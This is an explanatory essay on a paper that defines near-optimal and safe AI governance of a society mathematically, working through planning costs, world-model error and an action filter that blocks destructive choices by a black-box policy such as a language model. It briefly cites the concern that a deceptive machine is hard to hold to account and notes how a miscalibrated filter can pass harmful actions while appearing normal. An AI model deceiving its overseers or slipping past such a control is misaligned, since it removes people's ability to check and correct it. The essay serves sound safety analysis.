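# Safety as avoiding destructive states, compared with near-optimal social welfare

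## Decisions for a society as a mathematical problem

Suppose a machine makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates or dividing up public spending. People can hold it to different standards. Near-optimality requires it to do almost as well for the society as anything could. Safety, a less demanding standard, requires only that it never bring the society to a point from which no later decision could make life acceptable again. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), computer scientists at ETH Zürich, defined both standards mathematically in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

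Machines with this kind of authority hardly exist yet. Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, but the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* treats the appointment as symbolic, since the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), warns that systems able to act on a government's behalf are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The closest experiments are simulations. In *LLM Economist*, by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), a language model proposed tax schedules for up to a hundred simulated workers, each also played by a language model. When each tax year lasted long enough for the workers to adapt, the tax-setting model reached 90 per cent of the optimal social welfare.

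Berdoz and Wattenhofer want an assurance beforehand, which a score like that cannot give. They argue that every existing measure of alignment is *a posteriori*, meaning that a system counts as aligned until someone catches it misbehaving, for example in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. They consider this too weak for decisions about a society, because the harm from a single bad action could outweigh the benefits of all the good ones, and people have trouble holding a deceptive machine to account. Voters would also not trust a human politician with hidden motives and no track record.

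An assurance in advance requires a theory of social welfare to measure in numbers how well a society is doing. It also requires a model of the world that does not depend on the machine, to predict roughly what each available action would do. A Markov decision process combines the two.

### States, actions and long-run welfare

A Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision-maker picks an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with transition probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, a state describes every member of the society and their surroundings, and the actions are the decisions the society has delegated. They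 allow infinitely many states but only finitely many actions, which seems a mild restriction because the society chooses what to delegate. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

Let W(s) stand for social welfare in state s. The long-run welfare of a policy, starting from state s₀, is the expected sum

W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks the weight of each later step. The sum starts with the next state, since no action can change the present one. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify discounting by the observation that people prefer rewards sooner. It also keeps an infinite sum finite: a society with welfare 1 at every step for ever has long-run welfare 1/(1 − γ).

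The running example is a society whose welfare at each step lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, its long-run welfare lies between 0 and 20, and equals 12 if welfare stays at 0.6 forever. The weight of a step halves roughly every 14 steps, and the first 45 steps carry about 90 per cent of the total weight. All the steps after the hundredth together add at most 0.12 to long-run welfare. If a step is a year, this choice of γ means that a policy that ruins the society a century from now loses almost nothing on this measure.

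The best attainable welfare, V*(s), is the highest long-run welfare that any policy could achieve starting from s. It describes what the state still makes possible, whoever or whatever is in charge. A companion quantity, Q*(s,a), is the best attainable welfare after taking action a first:

Q*(s,a) = expected value of W(s′) + γV*(s′)

V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) among the available actions. Suppose a tax cut is certain to lead to a state with welfare 0.9, from which the best attainable welfare is 4, while an alternative budget is certain to lead to a state with welfare 0.5, from which the best attainable welfare is 12. The tax cut has a Q* of 0.9 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.7, and the alternative budget has a Q* of 0.5 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.9. A machine that considered only the welfare of the next state would choose the tax cut and lose more than half of the welfare the society could have had.

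### From individual utilities to social welfare

W(s) has to come from somewhere, and in this framework it comes only from how well off each person is. A theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu guarantees that anyone whose preferences over states are complete, transitive and continuous has a utility function u(s), a number that is higher for one state than for another exactly when the person prefers it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have each person report utilities within fixed bounds, and combine the N reports with a power mean:

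W(s) = ((u₁(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N)^(1/q)

The parameter q sets how much the worse-off count. At q = 1 the formula gives the plain average, the utilitarian rule. As q approaches 0 it becomes the N-th root of the product of all utilities, which economists call Nash welfare, and as q goes to −∞ it becomes the utility of the worst-off person, the egalitarian rule. The choice can reverse a decision. Here are two states of a society of three people:

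| Rule | Utilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Utilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Product (q = 0) | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Worst-off person (q = −∞) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The average favours the unequal state, and the other two rules favour the equal one. The choice of rule also matters for learned policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, an earlier system in which a neural network learns to set taxes. In a one-step economy whose best tax schedule economists can derive mathematically, the system finds that schedule to within statistical noise. In more complex economies, it finds schedules that the textbook analysis does not, but their ranking depends on the welfare function the designer picked.

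The designer has less freedom to choose a rule than the formula suggests, because each rule requires certain comparisons between people to be meaningful. Debreu's theorem does not justify these comparisons, since stretching one person's utility scale leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If utilities are not comparable between people at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and no rule meets the usual conditions of fairness and consistency. If gains and losses are comparable across people but levels are not, the average is the only rule that meets Berdoz and Wattenhofer's conditions. If one can say who is worse off than whom and nothing more, the only rules that meet them are the utility of the worst-off person and that of the best-off person. The product requires comparisons of ratios, such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice".

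*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, shows how to avoid that last requirement. The product rule needs no comparison between people if everyone's gains are measured from a fixed benchmark outcome. The tutorial's example is an electricity grid that cannot take all the solar power its customers generate. If the benchmark is that no one may feed in any power, the operator can multiply the customers' gains together without knowing how much a lost kilowatt-hour hurts each of them, since rescaling one customer's gains leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. However, this method satisfies only a weaker form of one of Arrow's conditions, because the ranking of two outcomes may now also depend on the benchmark.

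The running example averages individual utilities, which range from 0 to 1, so it assumes that a gain of 0.1 to one person matters as much as the same gain to anyone else. The average is also technically convenient because Berdoz and Wattenhofer's results hold for it even when a utility is exactly 0, whereas for other values of q they require utilities above zero. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set aside the question of whether real utilities are comparable in this way as philosophical, and fairly remark that every system built on human feedback faces it.

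### The social Markov decision process

A social Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which the reward for an action is the expected social welfare of the state that follows it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a policy's long-run welfare equals its value in the ordinary sense, so existing results about Markov decision processes apply to societies.

The definition also requires computing welfare across people at each step before averaging it over chance and adding it up over time. This order can change which decision is best, as Hall and colleagues show with a task that a controller must assign twice between two agents. Giving the whole task to one agent puts a burden of 10 on that agent and none on the other, while splitting it puts a burden of 8 on each. Splitting is better if we judge by the worst-off agent at each step, because those burdens add up to 16 rather than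 20. But if we judge by the worst-off agent's total over both steps, taking turns is better, because each agent then bears 10 rather than 16. A social Markov decision process judges step by step, so under any rule other than the average it can miss the value of compensating someone later for a burden imposed now.

When welfare is the average across people, the order of aggregation doesn't change the answer. When a different rule is applied to people's totals, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best action can depend on what each person has already received as well as on the current state, so the policy needs a memory. Adding the running totals to the state solves this but makes the state larger.

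Using the same γ for everybody is also an assumption. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes Alice and Bob, who own a hotel and can pay once to expand it for permanently higher profits. Both receive the same money, but Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice would expand immediately, and Bob never would. The plan with the highest combined welfare is to run the hotel as it is for two years and then expand. A fixed rule that assigns one action to each state can't express this plan, because the hotel is in the same state in the first year as in the third.

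Berdoz and Wattenhofer further assume that the society keeps the same members with the same preferences, and that a given level of utility means the same thing at every step. They need this because a promise about future welfare has no clear meaning if the measure of welfare changes. The assumption is strong for a machine that sets taxes over decades, since people are born and die, and they change their minds, partly in response to policy. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that fixed preferences are open to challenge, but say it is unclear how to model changing ones. They also make the demanding assumption that the people who report utilities can observe and judge an entire state of society.

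### The world model and its error

Nobody knows the true transition probabilities p of a society. A game-playing program can learn them by trying each move thousands of times, but a government cannot try out a banking crisis to see what follows. The machine therefore plans with a world model, written p̂, which estimates how likely each next state is after each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave open where the model comes from; expert knowledge, rules of thumb and statistical fitting would all do. What matters to them is how far it is from the truth, and they measure that with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

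D(p‖p̂) = sum over all s′ of p(s′) × ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′))

The divergence is zero when the model is exactly right, and it grows as the model underestimates the probability of things that really happen. Suppose the true probability that an action leads to a crisis is 10 per cent, and the model's estimate is 5 per cent. The divergence is then 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95), or about 0.021. If the model's estimate were zero, the divergence would be infinite.

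A lemma in the paper uses this number to bound the error in expected welfare. If the divergence is at most d, the expected value of any quantity under the model differs from its true expected value by at most 2√(d/2) times the quantity's range (a different expression applies for large d). Long-run welfare in the standing example has a range of 20, so a divergence of 0.021 permits an error of about 4.1. The actual error in the crisis case cannot exceed 1, because the model misplaces only 5 per cent of the probability. The lemma's bound is therefore about four times the largest possible error here, and a guarantee that relies on the lemma is also conservative.

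The guarantees also depend on the largest divergence over all states and actions, so one badly modelled action in one rare state determines the value for the whole model. Computing the divergence exactly requires knowing the true p, which the model approximates, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate.

Even with a perfect world model, the machine's estimate of welfare would contain some error, because it samples possible futures from the model and asks a limited number of people how they would rate them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer account for this error with the phrase "probably approximately", which they take from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning. In that theory, a learner who sees random examples succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule has an error of at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, which allows for an unlucky draw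 of examples.

A near-optimal policy, called "probably approximately aligned", comes within a tolerance ε of the best attainable welfare with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, ε = 1 permits a loss equivalent to 0.05 of welfare at every step forever. The failure probability δ covers only the chance that the machine's samples are misleading, not the chance that the society comes to ruin. A safe policy also has a δ of this kind, but it replaces the tolerance with a threshold ω, the lowest acceptable long-run welfare.

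## What near-optimality requires and what it costs

A policy is probably approximately aligned, or δ-ε-PAA in the notation of Berdoz and Wattenhofer, if for any given state s the inequality

long-run welfare of the policy from s ≥ V*(s) − ε

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

This requirement is demanding because it applies to "any given state." A policy that runs an ordinary economy very well but mishandles a war is not near-optimal, however unlikely the war is.

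The definition compares the policy's welfare with V*(s), the best still attainable from the current state s. With ε = 2, the policy must achieve at least 14 where the best attainable welfare is 16, but only 1 where it is 3. A policy that takes over a ruined society can therefore leave it in misery and still count as near-optimal. If the policy causes the ruin itself, the damage also lowers its long-run welfare measured from the earlier, better state, where its shortfall from the optimum can be at most ε.

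Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists for any tolerance and failure probability if the world model is accurate enough. For every state and action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's must be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

where ΔU is the range of individual utilities, which is 1 in the running example. They also show that the policy is computable, by which they mean that the number of simulated futures and citizens' ratings it needs does not depend on the number of possible states, which may be infinite. But a computable policy can still need an astronomical amount of computation.

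### A tree of sampled futures

The proof constructs a planner that produces such a policy. The planner adapts sparse sampling, an algorithm that *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents for problems with too many states to list. Sparse sampling computes an action only for the current state, instead of working out a full policy in advance. It uses a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The planner only needs averages, which a few samples can estimate well even though they give a poor picture of everything that might happen next.

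Kearns and colleagues assumed that the simulator is correct and the rewards are known. Berdoz and Wattenhofer replace the simulator with the imperfect world model and the rewards with ratings from a random panel of n citizens. At each decision, the planner does the following:

1. For each available action, it draws K possible next states from the world model. The panel rates each of them, and the planner combines the ratings with the welfare rule and averages the results. This estimates welfare at the next step.
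2. For each action, it draws another C possible next states and estimates the best attainable welfare from each by running this same procedure there, looking one step less far ahead.
3. It adds the first average to γ times the second, which gives an estimate of Q*, the best attainable welfare after taking that action.
4. It stops at depth H and counts everything later as zero.
5. It takes the action with the highest estimate at the root. Once the world has moved to a new state, it starts again from there.

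With two actions and C = 3, each state in the tree has six successors, so there are 36 states after two steps and 216 after three.

H determines how much of the future the planner ignores, and n determines how well the panel represents the society. K and C both reduce the effect of unlucky draws, but C has to be much larger. In the running example, the welfare of one step has a range of 1, and the welfare of the whole future has a range of 20. Estimating an average equally well over a range 20 times as wide takes 400 times as many samples. Discounting lowers this factor slightly, so C is 361 times K in the theorem.

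### How small errors grow

The proof first bounds the error in each estimate of Q*. Every level of the tree adds new errors, because the panel, the K samples or the C samples may be unrepresentative, and the world model may be wrong about the next step and what follows it. Each level also carries over the error from the level below, multiplied by γ. If the new errors add up to e at every level, the total error is at most e/(1 − γ), or 20e in the running example, plus the error from stopping at depth H.

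If every estimate is within α of the truth, the planner might overrate a bad action by α and underrate the best one by α, so it can lose up to 2α in a single choice. It can lose that much at every step, and with discounting the total loss is at most 2α/(1 − γ), or 40α in the running example. To guarantee a total loss of no more than 2, the planner has to estimate the best attainable welfare of every action to within 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 20.

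Errors in the world model grow by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), because a wrong probability distorts the estimated value of the entire future, not only the next step. Altogether, a model with divergence d can reduce welfare by up to √(8d) × ΔU/(1 − γ)³. Requiring this loss to be less than ε and solving for d gives the condition in the theorem, where the sixth power comes from squaring (1 − γ)³.

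Reducing the failure probability δ takes much less computation. All the estimates in the tree must be good at once, which raises the number of samples needed, but the chance of a bad draw falls exponentially as K grows. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that the planner can achieve δ = 0 by counting the expected loss from bad draws as part of ε. In the running example, this increases the required depth by only five steps.

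### The cost in the running example

If γ = 0.95 and ε = 2, then 1/(1 − γ)³ is 8,000 and the model has to satisfy 8,000 × √(8d) < 2. That means √(8d) must be below 0.00025, so d must be below about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹.

Suppose again that the true probability of a crisis after some action is 10 per cent. The model's estimate must lie between about 9.996 and 10.004 per cent. An estimate of 5 per cent has a divergence about 2.6 million times the limit. A government estimating this probability from records would need about 64 million cases of the same action in the same state to make its typical error small enough. It would also need comparable accuracy for every other action and state.

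Accepting a larger loss doesn't help much. At ε = 20, every policy meets the guarantee, because none can fall more than 20 below the best. Even then, the limit on d is only 7.8 × 10⁻⁷, so a model with a larger error gives no guarantee.

The computation is infeasible even with a perfect model. With such a model, the proof divides the tolerance equally between the panel, the K samples, the C samples and the cut-off at depth H. Each may contribute (1 − γ)²ε/8 = 0.0025 × 2/8 = 0.000625 per level. For the cut-off, 0.95^H must therefore be at most 0.000625. Dividing ln 0.000625 by ln 0.95 gives 143.8, so the tree must be 144 steps deep. If a step is a year, the panel must rate imagined societies up to 144 years ahead.

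With only two actions and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires K to be about 7.5 billion and C about 2.7 trillion, so each state in the tree has 5.4 trillion successors. After 143 rounds of branching, the lowest level holds about 10^1,820 states, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even if every action had just one possible outcome, so that a single sample was enough, two actions over 144 steps would produce 2^144 paths, or about 2 × 10^43.

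The theorem's requirements also depend heavily on how much the society cares about the future. The table shows them when ε is a tenth of the range of long-run welfare, with depths calculated for a perfect model.

| Discount factor γ | Steps until a step's weight halves | Permitted KL divergence | Depth H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 144 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 895 |

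Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 gives distant disasters more weight, but the world model then has to be about 600 times as accurate by this measure. Berdoz and Wattenhofer admit that their bounds are poor when γ is close to 1, and they think the bounds are hard to improve because the future is hard to foresee.

### How many citizens to ask

Polling a panel is cheap for a single question. When social welfare is the average of utilities between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n randomly chosen citizens differs from that of all N citizens by t or more is at most

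2 exp(−2nt² / ((1 − n/N)(1 + 1/m)))

where m is the smaller of n and N − n. In a country of 10 million people, a panel of about 18,400 is enough to be within 0.01 of the true average with 95 per cent probability.

The planner's requirement is much stricter, because its panel must be accurate to within 0.000625 for all the states in the tree at once. With the value of K above, the theorem's formula gives a panel that includes all but about 6,700 of the 10 million citizens.

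Other welfare rules require still larger panels, because a few very badly off people can change the result a lot and a random panel may miss them. Suppose utilities lie between 0.01 and 1, the panel is a small part of the population, and the error on a single question must be at most 0.01. The bound for the product rule (q = 0) then requires about 22 times as many citizens as the bound for the average. At q = −1, which gives even more weight to the worst-off, the factor is 40,000.

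The bound fails when social welfare is measured by the utility of the worst-off person. Only one person may be that badly off, and a panel of n citizens from a population of N omits that person with probability 1 − n/N. The other citizens' answers don't show how badly off the missing person is. Reducing the probability of a miss to 5 per cent requires a panel containing 95 per cent of the population. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore exclude this rule from their theorems, along with the rule that counts only the best-off person, so the planner's guarantee covers neither.

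### Whether better planning could lower the cost

Some of the computation is unavoidable without further assumptions. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree of yes-or-no decisions in which only one final state has any reward. A planner that can only query a simulator has to search for that state, and the number of candidates doubles with each decision.

The same construction works in the running example. Suppose that exactly one sequence of 45 decisions leads to permanent welfare of 1, and that welfare is 0 otherwise. Missing that sequence lowers discounted welfare by 20 × 0.95^44, or about 2.1, which exceeds the tolerance. There are 2^45 possible sequences, or about 35 trillion. That is a large number to search, but it is far smaller than 10^1,820, so the lower bound does not rule out much better algorithms.

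Kearns and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the computation. The planner can merge identical states in the tree, or use a rough estimate of long-run welfare instead of zero at the lowest level. It can also draw fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less. This last change reduces their algorithm's running time to its square root, but that only brings 10^1,820 down to 10^910.

A more radical change is to stop the tree from branching. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, draw one common set of possible states for each future step and evaluate every candidate action against it, giving more weight to the states that the action makes more likely. The number of samples then grows with the fifth power of the depth instead of exponentially. For the running example, their bound comes to roughly 6 × 10¹² samples and 5 × 10²³ calculations. These figures leave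 out constants, logarithmic factors and a further factor that depends on how much the futures overlap.

That factor could be very large for a society. The method works well when different decisions lead to similar sets of possible states, as they often do in the control tasks on which Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested it, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. In the tree of yes-or-no decisions, every sequence leads to a different state, so the common set would have to cover all of them and the exponential growth would return. I expect the least overlap for decisions that send a society down very different paths, which are also the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

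Two older algorithms exploit other kinds of structure. The planner in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026; first appeared in 2016) explores only states that near-optimal policies can reach, so it needs few samples when there are few such states. *SmoothCruiser*, from *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026; first appeared in 2019), needs far fewer samples than sparse sampling if the objective includes a large bonus for choosing actions at random. The advantage disappears with a small bonus, and a government that used a large one would be pursuing something other than social welfare.

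If the number of states is finite, a different approach is possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the best possible rate for planners that can sample any state and action: the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, but only with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). In the running example, this is on the order of 4,000 samples per state. But a society of 100 people, each either employed or unemployed, already has about 10³⁰ states.

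### Whether the world model must be so accurate

All of these algorithms still need an accurate world model, but the limit of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ looks stricter than necessary. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) calculate the exact maximum gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. They then show that a policy optimal in the model loses at most twice this gap in reality. Their argument compares the same policy in the model and in reality, so it avoids one of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ) in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof.

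In the running example, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a divergence of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, some 1,800 times the earlier limit. This assumes that the planner finds the best policy in the model, but if its policy is slightly worse than that, the loss grows only by the difference. The new limit allows the model's estimate of the 10 per cent crisis risk to be wrong by about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.004. This is much easier to meet, but still very demanding for a model that has to cover every decision in every state of a society.

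Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved much in general, because they also construct a case in which a policy's value in the model differs from its true value by the full amount of the bound. In this case, a society is in a good state that lasts forever, but the model wrongly includes a small chance at each step of entering a permanently bad one. If that chance is 1 per cent, long-run welfare is 16.6 in the model, while its true value is 20. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the bound is tight, further gains have to come from training models differently, not from sharper analysis.

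One could instead accept that the model is wrong and plan for the worst case. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) modifies sparse sampling to consider every world within a given distance of the model and choose the action with the best worst-case result. In the paper's experiments, this led to far fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary sparse sampling when the model was wrong. But the policy is only guaranteed to come close to the best worst-case welfare, which can be well below V*(s), so it may not be near-optimal in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense. The size of the search tree also still grows exponentially with its depth.

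Training a policy directly, without an explicit model, does not clearly help either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent performs nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can recover an accurate model of its environment from its choices alone. For example, if its success rate is at least 90 per cent of the best possible on goals with about 2,000 successive parts, one can use its choices to estimate a 10 per cent transition probability to within one percentage point.

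The theorem does not quite apply to a government, though. It concerns agents that can pursue many goals, whereas a near-optimal policy pursues only social welfare. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible disasters. Still, it suggests that a system capable enough to govern well in general would have to learn much of what an explicit world model contains.

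Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves doubt that near-optimal policies could be a primary tool for social decisions. They expect that better algorithms might partly solve the computation problem, but not the prediction problem. In most realistic settings, the accuracy of the world model depends on the state of human knowledge, so a society has to accept whatever tolerance its best model allows. The planner would then be maximising what they call "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They therefore propose a more modest use of the same estimates, which is to block dangerous actions that some other policy might take.

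## What safety requires and how an action filter enforces it

The policy that Berdoz and Wattenhofer want to make safe can be anything that chooses actions, for example a program built on a language model. They treat it as a black box, so they assume nothing about its goals or how it works. A policy is δ-ω-safe if, in any current state s, the inequality

expected value of V*(s′) ≥ ω

holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every action that the policy has any chance of taking. Here s′ is the state that follows the action, and V*(s′) is the best attainable welfare from there.

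A state is destructive if the best long-run welfare attainable from it is below ω. In the running example, ω is 10, the long-run welfare of a society whose welfare stays at 0.5 forever. The tax cut leads to a state with welfare 0.9, from which the best attainable long-run welfare is 4. That state is destructive even though people are very satisfied when they arrive in it. The definition is meant to identify this kind of trap.

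### What the definition allows

The inequality concerns the best that any policy could achieve from the next state, regardless of what the machine does there. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that every action of a safe policy keeps social welfare above a threshold, but the definition is weaker than that. A policy could hold a society at welfare 0.1 forever, which gives a long-run welfare of only 2, and still be safe as long as some other policy could bring the society back to 10. Because "any policy" includes policies that nobody knows how to find, a state with an escape route is not destructive even if no one would ever discover the route.

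For an action to count as safe, the best attainable welfare only has to reach ω on average over the possible next states. Suppose ω is 10 and an action is equally likely to lead to a perfect society, where V* is 20, or to one where welfare is zero forever. The expected V* is 10, so the action counts as safe. An action can also count as safe when the next state will almost certainly be destructive, if V* there is only slightly below ω. For example, if V* is 9.99 with 99.9 per cent probability and 20 otherwise, its expected value is just above 10.

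The condition covers one step at a time, and the total risk can grow high even if the policy meets it in every state. For example, an action might lead to a V* of 16 with 90 per cent probability and a V* of 2 with 10 per cent probability. Its expected value is 14.6, well above the threshold. But if the policy faces the same choice ten times in a row and takes this action each time, the society has about a 65 per cent chance of ending up in the bad state.

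The definition is strict in that it covers even an action the policy takes once in a million decisions. This makes sense for a black-box policy, since nobody can be sure that a rare action will stay rare. Language models normally give every possible output some probability above zero, so a policy that samples its actions from one is safe without a filter only if every available action is safe in every state.

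### From the definition to a filter

Let r(s,a) be the expected welfare of the next state. Since Q*(s,a) equals r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of V*(s′), that expected value is at least ω exactly when

Q*(s,a) ≥ γω + r(s,a)

Nobody knows r or Q* exactly. But r cannot exceed U_max, the highest possible utility, so an action is certainly safe if Q*(s,a) is at least γω + U_max. The filter estimates Q* with the planner from the previous section, and this estimate, written Q̂, may be too high. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore add a margin α, which they make large enough that any given estimate is within α of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The filter allows an action if

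Q̂(s,a) ≥ γω + U_max + α

If an action passes the filter and its estimated value is within α of the true value Q*, then Q* is at least γω + U_max, so the action is safe. Apart from the calculation of α, this is the whole proof of the paper's theorem that the filter makes any black-box policy δ-ω-safe.

Filters of this kind are older than the theorem and come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and some errors are unacceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "shield" that removes every action that would violate a safety rule and gives the learning program a list of the rest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of such methods by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, calls this approach action masking and distinguishes it from replacing an unsafe action with some safe one and from moving it to the nearest safe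 one. Moving to the nearest safe action could work for a tax rate, but it requires a measure of distance between actions, and unrelated laws have no obvious one.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer link the guarantee to the accuracy of the world model. They point out that earlier planning methods mostly assume the true probabilities are known. Their filter also needs a much broader model than most shields do. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields from a simplified model that leaves out everything irrelevant to the safety rule, such as the parts of a maze that don't affect collisions. When the rule is a threshold on a society's long-run welfare, the model has to include everything that could substantially affect anyone's welfare.

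### Three proposals in the running example

With ω = 10, γω + U_max is 9.5 + 1 = 10.5. Suppose α is 1, so an action needs an estimate of at least 11.5. A black-box policy is choosing among the tax cut, the alternative budget from the earlier example and a railway programme. Each has only one possible next state. All the numbers are invented.

| | Tax cut | Alternative budget | Railway programme |
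|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the black-box policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Welfare of the next state | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best attainable welfare from there | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| True Q* | 4.7 | 11.9 | 10.75 |
| Estimated Q* | 5.3 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Filter's decision | blocked | allowed | blocked |

The filter rightly blocks the tax cut, which the black box ranked highest. It also blocks the railway programme, which is safe because the best attainable welfare after it is 11. The alternative budget passes partly by luck. Its estimate could have been anywhere between 10.9 and 12.9 and still been within the margin, so the filter might have blocked it with a different draw of samples. With these settings, an action whose next state has welfare 0.5 is sure to pass only if the expected V* is at least about 12.6, again assuming the estimate is within the margin.

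The railway programme fails because the filter uses U_max in place of r. If the filter used the next state's actual welfare of 0.3, the threshold would be 9.5 + 0.3 + 1 = 10.8, and the estimate of 11.2 would exceed it. Using U_max never lets a destructive action through, but it puts actions that lower welfare at first and raise it later at a disadvantage. This seems avoidable, because the planner already estimates the welfare of the next step and the welfare of everything after it as separate averages. The filter could compare only the second average with γω plus a margin, and the same proof shows that this margin need not be larger than α.

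Only the alternative budget is left, so the filtered policy takes it with certainty. When several actions pass, the filter should divide each one's probability by Π(s), the total probability the black box gave to the allowed actions, as Krasowski and colleagues do. The new probabilities add up to 1 and keep the same ratios to each other. Berdoz and Wattenhofer divide by 1 − Π(s) instead, in both the preprint and the published version. That would give the budget a probability of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and leave the rest unassigned. This is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect the theorem, because safety depends only on which actions have a probability above zero.

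### What the margin consists of

The margin α is the sum of three terms. For the average welfare rule they are:

- **Model error:** 2ΔU√(d/2) / (1 − γ)², where d is the world model's largest KL divergence. (A smaller expression replaces √(d/2) when d is large.)
- **Sampling error:** ΔU√L / (1 − γ) × [√((N − n)/(nN)) + 1/√(2K) + γ/((1 − γ)√(2C))], where L = ln(12(C|A|)^(H−1)/δ) and |A| is the number of available actions.
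- **Limited look-ahead:** γ^H ΔU / (1 − γ).

Model errors build up through the search tree as they do for the near-optimal planner. In the running example, the first term is 800√(d/2), and more computation doesn't reduce it. Keeping it below 1 requires a divergence d of less than about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the example above assumes an extremely accurate world model.

In the second term, the part for the panel disappears if all N citizens answer, and the other two parts shrink as K and C grow. L accounts for the number of estimates in the tree.

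The third term covers the welfare that the planner leaves out after H steps. It is about 2 for a tree 45 steps deep and 0.12 for one of 100 steps. The filter does not really need this term. Utilities are never negative, so counting everything after step H as zero can only make the planner's estimates too low. This may block a safe action, but it cannot let a destructive one through. With the term included, the short look-ahead counts against a good action twice, by lowering its estimate and by raising the threshold it must meet.

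The same observation fixes a small gap in the proof. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that an estimate of zero is wrong by at most ΔU/(1 − γ), which is true only if the lowest possible utility is zero. For every welfare rule except the average, they require utilities above zero, so the error can be larger. The filter is still safe because the error is always in the cautious direction.

The theorem holds for any values of H, K, C and n, and for a world model of any quality. The near-optimal planner, by contrast, has no guarantee if the model or the samples fall short of what its theorem requires. With the filter, poor information raises α, so fewer actions pass. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that with a sufficiently inaccurate model, the filtered policy would take no action.

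Whoever sets up the filter has to estimate d. If the estimate is too low, α is too small, and the filter may allow destructive actions while appearing to work normally. This risk is not included in δ.

### What the failure probability covers

For a given state and action, the inequality in the definition is either true or false, because the expected value already accounts for chance in the world, such as whether a reform leads to a boom or a crisis. Only the filter's verdict is random, since it depends on which futures the planner samples and which citizens are on the panel. δ limits the probability that misleading samples cause the filter to pass a given destructive action.

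Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that the filter can bound "the probability of a destructive decision" by any desired δ. A destructive decision here is an action that violates the inequality. A gamble with a 40 per cent chance of permanent zero welfare and a 60 per cent chance of perfection doesn't violate it, because the expected V* is 12. Its Q* is also 12, so with α = 1 and an exact estimate, it would pass the filter even if δ were one in a billion.

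Shields in reinforcement learning often limit the chance of ruin directly. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the program takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. In one of their examples, the shield allows an action only if this probability is at most 0.05 over 15 steps. Setting δ to 0.05 in a δ-ω-safe policy does not guarantee such a limit.

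For a near-optimal policy, δ can be zero because the tolerance ε can absorb the average loss from unlucky draws. The definition of safety has no such tolerance and requires δ to be above zero.

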